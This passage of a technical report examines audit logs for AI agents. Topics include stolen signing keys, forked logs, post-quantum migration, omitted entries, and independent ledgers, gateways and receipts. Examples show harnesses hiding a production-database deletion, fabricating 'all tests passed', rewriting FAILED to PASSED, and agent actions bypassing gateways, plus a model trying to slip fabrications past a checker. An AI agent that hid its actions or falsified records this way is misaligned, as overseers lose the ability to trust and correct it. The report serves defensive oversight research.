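Key theft also gives a dishonest operator an excuse to disown its own entries. The operator can claim that a thief wrote entry 7, and can even leak its own key to make the claim believable. Fernandez proves that nobody can deny a decision that carries their valid signature, but the proof assumes that only the signer has the key, and the paper puts stolen keys outside its scope. In a dispute, the parties would argue about whether the key was stolen. A checkpoint from before the alleged theft settles the dispute for the entries it covers.

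### The exposure of DigiCert's CT Log 2 key

On 3 May 2020, the certificate authority DigiCert discovered that an intruder had broken into the servers of one of its certificate logs, CT Log 2, the evening before. Rowley (2020) announced the break-in the same day in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. DigiCert managed the servers with Salt, a program that sends commands from one master computer to many others. A flaw in Salt let anyone who could reach the master send commands without logging in. Anyone on the internet could reach DigiCert's master, because the hosting company had offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log.

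The intruder was conspicuous and ran other services on the machines. Rowley doubted that they had noticed the log's signing key, since requesting it from the master would have taken some knowledge of the system. But DigiCert couldn't prove that they hadn't requested it, so the company assumed that they had. Nobody could check this from the log, because copying a key leaves no trace in the entries and a thief who signs nothing creates no conflict for a monitor to find.

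Rowley at first said that any promise to log a certificate was suspect if the log had issued it after 19:00 on 2 May, the estimated time of the break-in. Less than two hours later, Rowley moved the cut-off earlier, to 17:00:02, the time on the last good checkpoint. Promises issued after that time did not appear in any tree signed before the break-in.

DigiCert used the rule from the example, but by Rowley's account the log published that checkpoint only on 3 May. This was after the break-in, when a thief could already have signed a checkpoint with any time on it, so the cut-off depended on DigiCert's own records. The hour was also unclear, because Rowley gave the times in Mountain Standard Time, while DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) put the cut-off at 5 pm Mountain Daylight Time, an hour earlier.

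Chrome chose a later cutoff date, almost a day after the break-in. According to O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, Chrome retired the log on 19 May but still counted promises already embedded in certificates if they were dated no later than 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May, when the log stopped taking new entries. When a reader asked about the gap, O'Brien replied that the date had nothing to do with whether Chrome trusted the key. Every affected certificate also had a promise from another log in good standing, which protected the user. An earlier date would have invalidated certificates without making anyone safer, and rejecting the log altogether would have broken millions of them.

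DigiCert asked certificate authorities to replace the promises issued after its cut-off. Its three other logs were unaffected because they ran on separate infrastructure. DigiCert had planned to stop signing with CT Log 2 on 1 May, the day before the break-in, but postponed this after industry feedback.

Few verifiers of AI logs could be as lenient as Chrome was, because an approval like the one in entry 5 usually exists in only one log. If that log's key is stolen, everything after the last clean checkpoint stays in doubt. An operator could record approvals and model digests in two logs, with keys on separate infrastructure, so that a verifier could rely on the other log after a theft.

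### Making the key harder to steal or misuse

A hardware security module stops an intruder from copying the key, so the intruder can't sign anything more once the operator removes them from the host. But during the break-in the intruder can request any number of signatures, including on future-dated checkpoints, and use them later.

Security proofs can hide this limit. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, assumes that the key stays in such a module or in a protected part of the processor, and proves that an attacker can't forge audit records. However, the definition of a forgery excludes every record that the signing software produced on request, even if the attacker requested it. An intruder who gets the harness to sign a false approval has therefore forged nothing in the sense of the theorem. (The proof also counts a second valid signature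 on the same record as a forgery, which its stated assumption about signatures doesn't rule out. This gap is harmless, because a second signature doesn't change what the record says.)

A module that also stores the last size and root it signed, and requires a consistency proof before signing again, would not sign a fork, but it would still sign false new entries.

Threshold signing requires several keys for each signature. Fernandez tested a version in which at least two registered people must sign a decision. In 2,000 attempts with one captured key, the verifier never accepted the decision. This is the only possible result if the program works, because one key yields only one valid signature and the verifier requires two.

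The harder question is how often a thief gets two keys at once. Suppose there are three keys, any two are enough to sign, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If the same management software controls all three machines, as Salt controlled DigiCert's servers, one flaw can expose all the keys, and the chance stays near 5 per cent. Threshold signing also requires each signer to check what it signs, because three machines that automatically sign whatever the log server sends them are no better than one.

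Short-lived keys limit the range of entries a thief can forge. If the log writer uses a new key each day and erases the old one, a thief who breaks in on Wednesday can't forge Tuesday's entries, as with the key-evolving schemes. But the thief can still use Wednesday's key a year later to sign more entries dated Wednesday. An expiry date helps only if the verifier also requires outside evidence that the checkpoint existed before the key expired. The daily keys also need to be signed by a longer-lived key, which the operator should keep offline because whoever steals it can create a valid key for any day.

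The agent shouldn't be able to reach the log's key, and in Hood's draft only the platform that issues the agent's identity holds it. The drawback is that one platform key signs both the identity documents and the log entries for every agent on the platform. Somebody who steals it can create a false agent and a matching record of its approval. Hood leaves the rules for witnesses, who could limit this damage, to a future version.

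### Changing and revoking keys

When a log changes its key, verifiers need a reason to accept the new one. In Mih's draft, the log writer adds an entry that names the new key and signs it with the old one. A thief who has the old key can do the same and name a key of their own. A witness will accept the thief's entry if it arrives first and correctly extends the log. The witness will then refuse the real operator's next checkpoint, which alerts the operator to the theft if the operator also uses that witness.

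The operator can prevent a false rotation by choosing the next key in advance. It creates the next key pair, stores the private key offline and puts a hash of the public key in an early checkpoint. Verifiers then accept only a new key that matches the hash. A thief with the current key can still sign false entries but can't take over the log.

Backdating can also defeat revocation. Fernandez's verifier rejects decisions made after a key was revoked and accepts earlier ones, but it relies on the event time written in the record. If the company revokes a supervisor's key on Thursday, a thief who can also assemble the system's half of the record can sign it on Friday and date it Wednesday. A separate check rejects records above a certain age, which limits how far the thief can backdate a record while an agent is waiting for a decision. An auditor who reads the log months later can't use that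 check, because all the records are old by then. The revocation also has to reach the verifier, and a network attacker may block it.

After a theft, the operator should stop signing at once and collect the checkpoints that outsiders have received. Any checkpoint the operator didn't issue proves that the thief has used the key. The operator should then start a new log with a new key. In the first entry, it should record the last checkpoint that an outsider received before the earliest time the theft could have happened, and which later entries are in doubt.

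For a theft at 14:40, that is the checkpoint for entries 1 to 6. The operator can log entries 7 and 8 again, with outside evidence such as the cloud provider's record of the deletion. It must announce the new log through a channel that doesn't depend on the old key, such as a phone call, because the thief can sign announcements with it too.

### If the signature algorithm fails

If somebody finds a fast way to compute private keys from public ones, every key of that type is stolen at once. Hardware modules don't help, because the attacker needs only the public key. Threshold signing and rotation fail too if all the keys use the same algorithm.

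*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that its model Claude Mythos Preview had recovered working signing keys from two public keys published as challenges for the signature scheme HAWK-256. The attack took a few hours on one server. HAWK was only a candidate for a standard, and no deployed system was affected.

When a cryptographic algorithm fails, there is no break-in to investigate, and whoever discovers the failure may keep quiet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and the exact dates.

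In a statement on the National Security Agency (NSA) website, three US agencies confirmed that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA didn't name the affected algorithms. The public therefore doesn't know whether they include the signature algorithms that most logs use today, and a verifier would have to guess the earliest date on which those signatures could fail.

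A large quantum computer could break signatures based on elliptic curves, the only kind Hood's draft allows. A log that follows this draft can't switch to a safer kind until a new version of the draft allows one. Mih's draft leaves the choice of signature algorithm open.

Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that replacing signatures has seemed less urgent than replacing encryption, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. This makes sense for a login, since a signature forged in 2036 can't open a session from 2026.

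Kao describes a "harvest-now, forge-later" attack on audit logs, in which someone copies a log today, waits until its signatures can be broken, and then produces altered records. Hospitals, banks and drug companies may have to keep audit logs for 10 to 30 years.

New entries can use post-quantum signatures, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The main standard, ML-DSA, remains unbroken after the lattice results of November 2026, and NIST (2026) is still confident in it. CIRG, a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest version of ML-DSA, though it expects the attack to improve (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026).

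CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and to make each scheme easy to replace. This is practical for checkpoints. Moving from the smallest version of ML-DSA, ML-DSA-44, to the largest, ML-DSA-87, would add about 2,200 bytes to each signature, or 3.2 megabytes a day at one checkpoint a minute. SLH-DSA, a standard based on hash functions instead of lattices, has signatures of at least 7,856 bytes in Kao's comparison. A processor core makes only about five of them a second, which is enough for checkpoints but not for signing each entry of a busy log.

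New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and the general federal deadline has moved from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to such algorithms in the first half of 2027.

### Preserving old entries

Kao compares three ways to migrate a log. A system that records 1,000 AI jobs a day has 3.65 million records after ten years. With ML-DSA-65, whose signatures take 3,309 bytes, the three methods require the following resources.

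| Method | New signatures | Added storage | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second signature to each new record | 365,000 a year | 1.2 GB a year | New records, while either scheme holds |
| Sign each old record again | 3.65 million | 12 GB | Old records, as they stand on the day of signing |
| Sign one Merkle root per 1,000 old records | 3,650 | 12 MB, plus about 320 bytes of hashes for each proof | Old records, as they stand on the day of signing |

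With SLH-DSA, re-signing every old record would take one processor core more than eight days, while signing the batch roots would take 12 minutes. A log that already uses a single Merkle tree needs even less computation, because one new signature on its latest root covers every entry.

The operator must re-sign the log before the old algorithm fails, because the new signature certifies whatever the log contains that day. Kao states the assumption that the operator signs honestly and that nobody has altered the log beforehand. An operator can broaden the approval in entry 5 the day before re-signing. Kao calls the batch method anchoring, but the operator signs the roots with its own key, and the method doesn't require anyone else to keep the roots.

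Checking the log against a hash that an outsider recorded earlier requires no such assumption about the operator. Suppose an insurer filed R8 in 2026. Ten years later, anyone may be able to forge the operator's signature, but a log with an altered entry 7 still won't produce R8. Quantum computers weaken hash functions such as SHA-256 much less than they weaken elliptic-curve signatures.

The insurer should keep the whole signed checkpoint or a hash of it, not just the root, R8. The root shows that the entries existed in 2026. The signed checkpoint also shows that the signature existed then, when only somebody with the key could have made it.

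A token from a timestamp authority needs more care because it is itself a signature. If the authority's algorithm fails, anyone can produce a token dated 2026. Before that happens, the holder has to get a new token that uses a stronger algorithm and covers both the old token and the checkpoint. If the hash function is also weakening, the holder must first rehash the entries with a better one. Each renewal protects the log only until the new algorithm fails, so somebody has to keep renewing for as long as the log may matter. Checkpoints that several independent parties have kept don't need new tokens, but the verifier then depends on those parties' records for the date.

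## What can a log with perfect integrity still not show?

Suppose every protection described so far works. Nobody has stolen a key, an auditor receives a checkpoint right after each entry, and independent witnesses cosign every checkpoint. In the eight-entry run, the harness can still forward the command that deletes the production database without writing an entry for it. The agent's report then becomes entry 7, and the finished log has seven entries and root R7.

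Every check still passes, including the consistency proof from R6 to R7, because the harness never committed to the missing entry.

A false entry also passes verification. If the harness records a harmless query while it sends the deletion, the hash of entry 7 is computed from the false text in the first place. Nobody changes the entry afterwards, so the hash still matches.

### Two histories, one log

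In October 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proved this observation. An auditor checks a claim by applying a rule to some records, which returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Take the claim that the agent sent no command to the production database, and consider two possible histories.

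| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the test database | Happened, entries 1 to 6 | Happened, entries 1 to 6 |
| Deletion of the production database | Did not happen | Happened, no entry |
| Agent's report that the migration works | Entry 7 | Entry 7 |
| Signed root | R7 | R7 |
| The claim is | True | False |

R(w) denotes the records that exist in history w, and V is the rule. If R(w1) = R(w2), then V(R(w1)) = V(R(w2)), because the records are the rule's only input. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because they cover the same seven entries in both histories.

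Under the proof's assumptions, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes and signs its own records and may leave out actions, but never records one it didn't take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter what they write. Any approval they record under someone's account is also assumed to come from the account's holder.

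The first assumption, that the harness doesn't invent entries, is generous, because a real harness can. Dropping it would only add histories that fit the same log, so the impossibility result would still hold. The assumption about independent writers is more doubtful in practice. The model counts a gateway run by the same company's IT department as independent, but a company that wants to deceive its insurer may control both the harness and the gateway.

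The result rules out certainty that nothing was omitted, but an auditor may still think an omission unlikely, for instance because the harness recorded every call in a series of surprise tests. The evidence for that judgement comes from the tests, and the log's cryptography adds nothing to it.

One genuine entry showing a forbidden deletion is enough to disprove the claim that an agent ran no forbidden commands, even if half the log is missing. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs a record that would have shown any forbidden command.

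### Four emails and three entries

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies the argument to an invented case. A firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and the firm claims that a person approves every external email. To make the claim checkable, the auditor narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent in March 2026. Each email must match a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a person must have approved that permission on a separate authorization server before the agent sent the email.

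The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It contains three external emails. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account, and no permission on the server matches the fourth.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that the harness doesn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the agent's account, in which case the claim doesn't cover the email. The verdict on this email is therefore "undecidable", even though the gateway revealed the gap. A gateway that recorded which program sent each message could settle the question, as could an account that only the agent can use.

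Another email in the same case does contradict the firm's claim. The agent's log and the gateway both show it, and the agent's log also records the user clicking a confirmation in the chat window. But the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no matching permission, so the only evidence of approval is the agent software's own record of the click. Entry 5 in the eight-entry run has the same weakness if only the harness recorded it, and even a genuine approval wouldn't show that the developer understood the script.

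### Harnesses that write false records

Dai and colleagues tested real harnesses in their Hearsay benchmark, which they published in September 2026 and extended in November. They first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept one, although three had an append-only log that only the framework itself wrote. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and was slightly more lenient on the last. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

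The researchers then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider write the record falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, reporting that all tests passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had rejected 35 of those 37, so most of the missing calls never ran, but they still matter to an investigator who wants to know whether an agent attempted something forbidden.

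### Can a careful reader notice?

Hearsay also measures how much a reader can learn from the harness's record. Five harnesses worked on fourteen short programming tasks, and three language models read the records. The models identified the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs from the records, compared with at most 17 per cent from the final code alone.

The readers were much worse at noticing tampering. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or invented one item in each copy, trying to make the change hard to spot. The readers saw the originals and the altered copies in separate sessions.

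| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most changes but also flagged two in five unaltered records as altered. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered from unaltered records, but it missed half of the alterations.

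The researchers also asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful. Neither could distinguish records with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. It rejected all 14 with the invented sentence, probably because those records contained no output from the supposed tests. Newer models may be better at spotting such clues, but no reader can detect an omission if the remaining text is what an honest run could have produced.

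### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer it runs on. Dai and colleagues placed a separate recorder at both points, and the harness can't write to its ledger. One part of the recorder logs every message between the harness and the model. The other logs every file that changes and every process that starts, along with its exit code.

A program then compares the two accounts. Items found only in the ledger are omissions from the harness's record, while items found only in the record are fabrications or rewrites. This comparison exposed all 28 false records that had passed the hash-chain check.

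The most convincing test used 84 new runs of three harnesses. The researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the first run. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The search for invented or rewritten text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them, but these were real gaps in SWE-agent's records.

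Fixing the rules first was important because the comparison has to ignore text that the harness itself adds, such as error messages. In an earlier test with 115 clean records, the exemptions named in advance left 37 false alarms, and only one remained after the researchers had seen the records and added more exemptions. The later result of 0 false alarms in 84 runs used rules fixed beforehand, but it is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming the runs are independent.

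A language model that knew the rules then tried to get 100 fabrications past the comparison. All 65 that contained new text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the run, and the original rules accepted all of them. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a one-line repair, which stopped all 50 in the second round.

These results come from five harnesses, tasks of at most seven minutes and a single operator, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works for days. A run's last tool output also never goes back to the model, so the ledger contains only the program's exit code for that output. The comparison missed one rewrite in the 84 runs, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such an output. Accidents tend to end runs, so an investigator may lack an outside copy of the output that matters most.

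A harness can also give the same false information to the model and the record, so that the model-side ledger contains it too. In 14 runs, the researchers made a harness replace failing test results with passing ones. Tests failed in 11 of those runs, and the exit code exposed the substitution each time. The exit code wouldn't expose an event that crosses neither boundary, such as a harness calling a cloud provider on its own from a process that was already running. The model would receive no message, no new process would start and no file would need to change. In the 84 runs, the sandbox blocked all other network connections, but many working agents need them.

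The operator runs the ledger and could rewrite it. The company that provides the model may have its own copy of each call, which the operator can't change. For the 84 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger byte for byte. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72 and 74 per cent of the calls. Without a copy that the operator can't change, the ledger can't protect a customer from the operator, though it can still protect an honest operator from its harness.

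### Gateways that every action must pass

Another way to get an independent record is to send all of an agent's actions through a gateway, which allows or blocks each one and logs the decision. The gateway has to write the entry before it lets the action proceed, because otherwise a crash can leave an action without a record.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a gateway that saves each decision to a hash chain in a database before answering the client, and returns an error if it can't save. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault by crashing, freezing or disconnecting the database, filling its storage, or disabling other components. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, the chain contained every decision that a client had received.

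As a control, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before it was safely on disk. Crashes then destroyed the entries for seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs. Every damaged chain still verified, because the lost entries were the newest.

The gateway's chain records decisions, but it doesn't show whether the agent acted on them. During the faults, the client never received an answer for 287 recorded decisions, and another 4,548 answers arrived after its two-second deadline. Under the strict setting, an agent refuses to act in such cases, so an auditor can't conclude from an entry that the action happened. By default, however, the software lets an agent act when the gateway doesn't answer and saves a local note that it did so.

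Saving first limits speed. On a single laptop, one customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second with acceptable delays, which is enough for several dozen agents that each make one call per second.

Shaw assumes that the operator is honest and that every action passes through the gateway. The second assumption often fails. *guardscope* (2026) tested which controls check an agent's action on each of 15 paths the action can take. Five paths bypassed every control outside the operating system's kernel. For example, a gateway that checks an agent's listed tools may never receive a request that the agent sends from inside a script.

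A recorder in the kernel covers more paths, but it also misses operations that its developers didn't connect to it, and it may not capture what an action contained. Like Nitro's log, the kernel records in *guardscope* wouldn't show which command a program sent to the cloud provider. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between covering an action and recording enough detail about it. A log may cover a database call but lack the query and returned data needed to reconstruct it. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks an agent's processes and files from the kernel, assumes that the kernel is trustworthy and that the agent has no kernel privileges, but an operator who owns the machine can usually change the kernel.

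### Records kept by counterparties

The service that receives a command is well placed to record it. In the eight-entry run, the cloud provider had to receive the deletion command to carry it out, so it would have the request even if an agent bypassed the harness's log and every gateway.

In Figuera's system, Sello, services encrypt the contents of their signed receipts so only the agent's owner can read them, and post the receipts to a public transparency log. Each receipt contains the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. Producing one takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

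The owner can't be sure of finding all the receipts. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but if the log's operator returns only ten of twenty matching receipts, all ten verify and their proofs don't reveal that the other ten are missing. The owner can download the whole log and search it, or have services submit each receipt to several logs.

Services can't sign receipts for work inside the agent's own machine, such as deleting local files. Figuera acknowledges that no services issue receipts yet, and until all of them do, a missing receipt will be ambiguous. Ordinary provider logs, such as Amazon's CloudTrail, are a more practical source of evidence today. They identify the account behind a request, so the problem of the fourth email remains if people and agents share accounts.

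### Reconciling two records

A second record reveals omissions only if somebody compares it with the first. *Disclosure Evidence* (Dogru, 2026), an IETF draft, describes such a comparison for agents that reach a database through a gateway. The database counts the statements it executes, grouped by pattern. The auditor takes the counts at the start and end of a period, then checks whether the gateway has a receipt for each object the statements touched.

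| Outcome | Example in the eight-entry run |
|---|---|
| Matched | Both records show work on the test database |
| Observed without receipt | The database server counted a deletion in production that the log lacks |
| Receipt without observation | The log shows a script run, but the server counted nothing |
| Excluded | A routine health check, left out under a rule stated beforehand |
| Indeterminate | The only matching entry has a time just outside the period |

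One request from an agent can cause several database statements, so the draft matches the objects accessed and forbids comparing the number of calls. One recorded query on the customer table can therefore hide any number of unrecorded queries on the same table in that period. Shorter periods reduce the problem.

Clock problems can also produce apparent mismatches. In one case, the software reported possible evidence of a bypass because a gateway's receipt was timestamped three seconds before a two-hour period began. The draft now requires such items to be reported as "indeterminate". Even a real mismatch doesn't prove wrongdoing, because a failed recorder or a misconfigured counter looks the same as an agent that avoided the gateway.

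The operator can influence the result by choosing what to exclude. The draft requires the operator to state each exclusion rule in a versioned file and include the file's hash in the result, so that readers can see the choice. Dogru notes that an operator who administers both the gateway and the database can suppress entries in both. Reconciliation only finds events that appear in one record but not the other, so it would miss an event suppressed in both.

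### Attesting the recorder

If an outsider knew exactly which software had written the log, the outsider could rule out a harness that someone had altered to leave things out. Remote attestation provides evidence of this kind. A security chip or a protected part of the processor hashes each piece of software as it loads and adds the hash to a register,

P_new = H(P_old || m)

where m is the hash of the new piece. As in a hash chain, the final value depends on every piece and on their order. The hardware signs this value together with a random number from the verifier, who compares it with the value expected for the approved software. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the strength of the evidence depends on the hardware's design, on up-to-date reference values and on trust in the manufacturer.

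*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) connects such a statement to an agent's log. The chip signs a hash of an action's recorded outcome along with the state of the machine. In a small trial, the verifier accepted the correct state, detected a changed value for the model, and rejected both a replayed old statement and a forged outcome. The trial used a software imitation of the chip, an invented record and a placeholder for the model's hash, so it shows that the protocol works but not how secure real hardware would be.

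Attestation establishes which program ran, but that program may be faulty. The copies of SWE-agent that lost tool calls were unmodified releases, so an attested SWE-agent would have produced the same incomplete records with a valid hardware signature. The verifier also needs to read and test the approved program's code to check that it records everything it should.

The operator can also run a second, unattested agent with the same passwords. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway that makes the tool calls. They haven't built this yet, and they expect it to make bypassing the recorder harder but not impossible. The operator could give the database password only to the attested gateway. But whoever created the password may have kept a copy, so the database's own record is still useful.

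### What independent records cost

| Record | Storage | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger of model messages and processes | At least 1.08 times the harness's record, 2.78 times as tested | Full conversations and tool outputs |
| Gateway log | One entry per decision, with the call's input and the result of each rule | What every agent asked to do |
| Signed receipts from services | 467 bytes per call | To the public, the service and which calls belong together |
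| Database counters | One hash and one count per statement pattern, for each reading | How often each kind of query ran |
| Attestation | One signed statement per check | Which software versions the operator uses |

Storage is rarely the obstacle. In the ledger that Dai and colleagues built, the independent part was only 8 per cent of the size of the harness's record. The rest was a copy of that record. The copy grew to 2.78 times the size of the original because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Receipts for 100,000 calls would take about 47 megabytes.

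Privacy is harder to protect, because a useful second record puts sensitive information in another place. A ledger of model messages may contain customers' personal data and company secrets, and an operator that asks its model provider not to store conversations loses the provider's copy as evidence. The public receipts in Figuera's design are encrypted, but each one names the service and contains a hash of the agent's access token, so anyone can count how often a token's holder used a particular service.

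Storing hashes and counts instead of the contents reduces the exposure. Hashing works poorly for short or predictable values, since anyone can hash likely guesses and compare the results. Dogru warns that even a count can be sensitive, for instance if it shows that a query returned national identity numbers. In that case the operator can keep the details private and publish only their hash, but an auditor needs the operator's permission to read them.

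*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends different views for different readers. An auditor would see policy versions and permissions, while a person affected by an action would see only that action, the reason given for it and how to contest it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes naming a second writer for each type of consequential action and keeping only the fields that the auditor's rule needs. For the missing entry 7, the cloud provider would need to keep the time, the agent's account, the type of command and the name of the database, but none of the customer data in it.

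## How well do current logs and draft standards for AI handle these threats?

Today's public logs for AI mostly cover software releases, not the actions of agents. Publishers of models and operators of AI servers can record each release in a log that anyone can read. For agents, none of the sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting its writer, and many of the proposed formats are still drafts.

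### Who can fork the logs for models?

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model and lists the hashes in a manifest. By default, it signs the manifest using Sigstore, the project that runs the public log Rekor. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties this account to a new key. The tool signs with this key, sends a record of the signature to Rekor and discards the key. Customers get the signature, the certificate and an inclusion proof with the model, and check that the certificate names the expected publisher.

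Because the key is so short-lived, a thief would do better to take over the publisher's account. The thief could then sign an altered model, but the signature would appear in Rekor under the publisher's name. The current version of Rekor has no search index, so the publisher would need a monitor reading the log to notice the signature.

An attacker must fork the log to hide the entry from the publisher. Only someone with Rekor's signing key can do this, which means Sigstore's operators or a thief. With a fork and the publisher's account, the attacker could give one customer an altered model whose entry exists only on that customer's branch. The customer's software would reject the model if the software required cosignatures from independent witnesses who had seen the public branch. Otherwise, somebody would have to compare the customer's checkpoint with the public one to detect the fork.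 Volunteers have cosigned Sigstore's log, but this protects only customers whose software requires the cosignatures.

The OpenSSF tool can also sign with an ordinary long-lived key. In that case it makes no log entry, so someone who steals the key can sign altered models without leaving a public trace.

Apple logs the software of Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. When it announced the service in 2024, Apple promised to publish a hash of every production build in an append-only log. A user's device sends its request only to servers that prove through attestation that they run a build in the log. Apple also gives researchers the software images and a tool that checks the log's consistency.

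Apple runs the log, signs the software and certifies the hardware, so it could fork the log alone. A device on a secret branch would receive a valid inclusion proof for a build that researchers had never seen. The researchers' tool would still find the public branch consistent, so they could detect the fork only by comparing their checkpoint with the device's. But singling out one person should be difficult, because requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. A thief who stole only the log's key couldn't exploit a fork, because Apple's servers run only software that Apple has signed.

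### What does a SCITT receipt prove?

Several designs for agent logs build on the Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) architecture, which Birkholz and colleagues published as an IETF standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. SCITT generalises Certificate Transparency to signed statements about any product. An issuer, such as a model's developer, signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the issuer's signature, applies its own published admission rules, then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. If the content is confidential, the issuer can submit a hash instead.

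A companion standard, RFC 9942, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), defines the format of the receipts. A receipt for entry 7 of the eight-entry run would contain an inclusion proof of three hashes and the service's signature on the root computed from the entry and those hashes. A verifier can check it offline, even years later.

In the split view described earlier, the service could give the engineers a receipt for the deletion under R8 and the auditor a receipt for the harmless query under R8′. Both receipts would pass verification. Birkholz and colleagues require that a service's log never fork, but they don't require witnesses, and they leave the security review of particular log structures to other documents. Receipts must support inclusion proofs but need not support consistency proofs, and a verifier may accept a statement after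 checking a single receipt. An ordinary verifier therefore has no way to tell whether the service has forked its log.

Receipts are also weaker evidence of a fork than signed checkpoints. In the format of Steele and colleagues, the signature covers the root, the signature algorithm and the type of tree. The log's size and the entry's position are in an unsigned part of the receipt. A wrong size usually makes the proof fail, but for the first entry of a log, the same three hashes produce the same root whether the receipt gives the size as 5, 6, 7 or 8.

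A receipt therefore doesn't give a verifier the signed log length needed to detect truncation. Two receipts with different roots don't prove a fork either, because the service hasn't signed that both roots belong to size 8. Someone with the full entries behind both roots can still prove the conflict. A service can avoid the problem by signing the size too. Hood's AGTP-LOG does this by placing a complete signed checkpoint in the protected part of each receipt.

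The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues lets a service respond to a key theft by rolling its log back to a point before the theft, adopting a new key and issuing new receipts. Suppose a thief may have had the key since 14:40, after entry 6. The service cuts the log to six entries, which removes any forgeries but also the honest entries 7 and 8. Those two are lost unless somebody registers them again. A witness that had cosigned all eight entries would refuse the shorter log under the old key. But the architecture identifies a service by its public key, so under a new key the shorter log counts as a new service's log.

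A dishonest operator could exploit this rule by falsely announcing a theft and rolling the log back to before an entry it wants to remove. Anyone who relies on such a service should keep the old checkpoints and ask for every removed entry. The standard also doesn't specify how to revoke keys, so an offline verifier who hasn't heard of the theft will keep accepting receipts signed by the thief.

An issuer can depend less on any one service by registering the same statement with several and attaching all the receipts. A verifier who requires receipts from two unrelated services is protected if only one of them forks its log. But an issuer can still choose not to register an embarrassing statement with any service.

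### Six drafts for agent logs

RFC 9942 and RFC 9943 went through IETF review and are Proposed Standards. The six documents below are Internet-Drafts, which the IETF asks people to cite only as work in progress. Anyone can submit a draft, its author can change or replace it at any time, and it expires within six months. Most of these six come from one or two people or a small company.

- *Agent Audit Trail* is a format for agents' actions. In June 2026 the IETF's document tracker listed the first version of Sharif (2026), *Agent Audit Trail*, as an individual submission that no part of the IETF had adopted. A second version followed on 19 August.
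- AGTP-LOG, by Hood, records when a platform creates, suspends, reinstates or revokes an agent. The second revision, from May, expired on 27 November.
- The framework by Kamimura (2026), *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, sets out requirements for records of automated decisions but no file format or protocol. The July version is valid until 22 January 2027.
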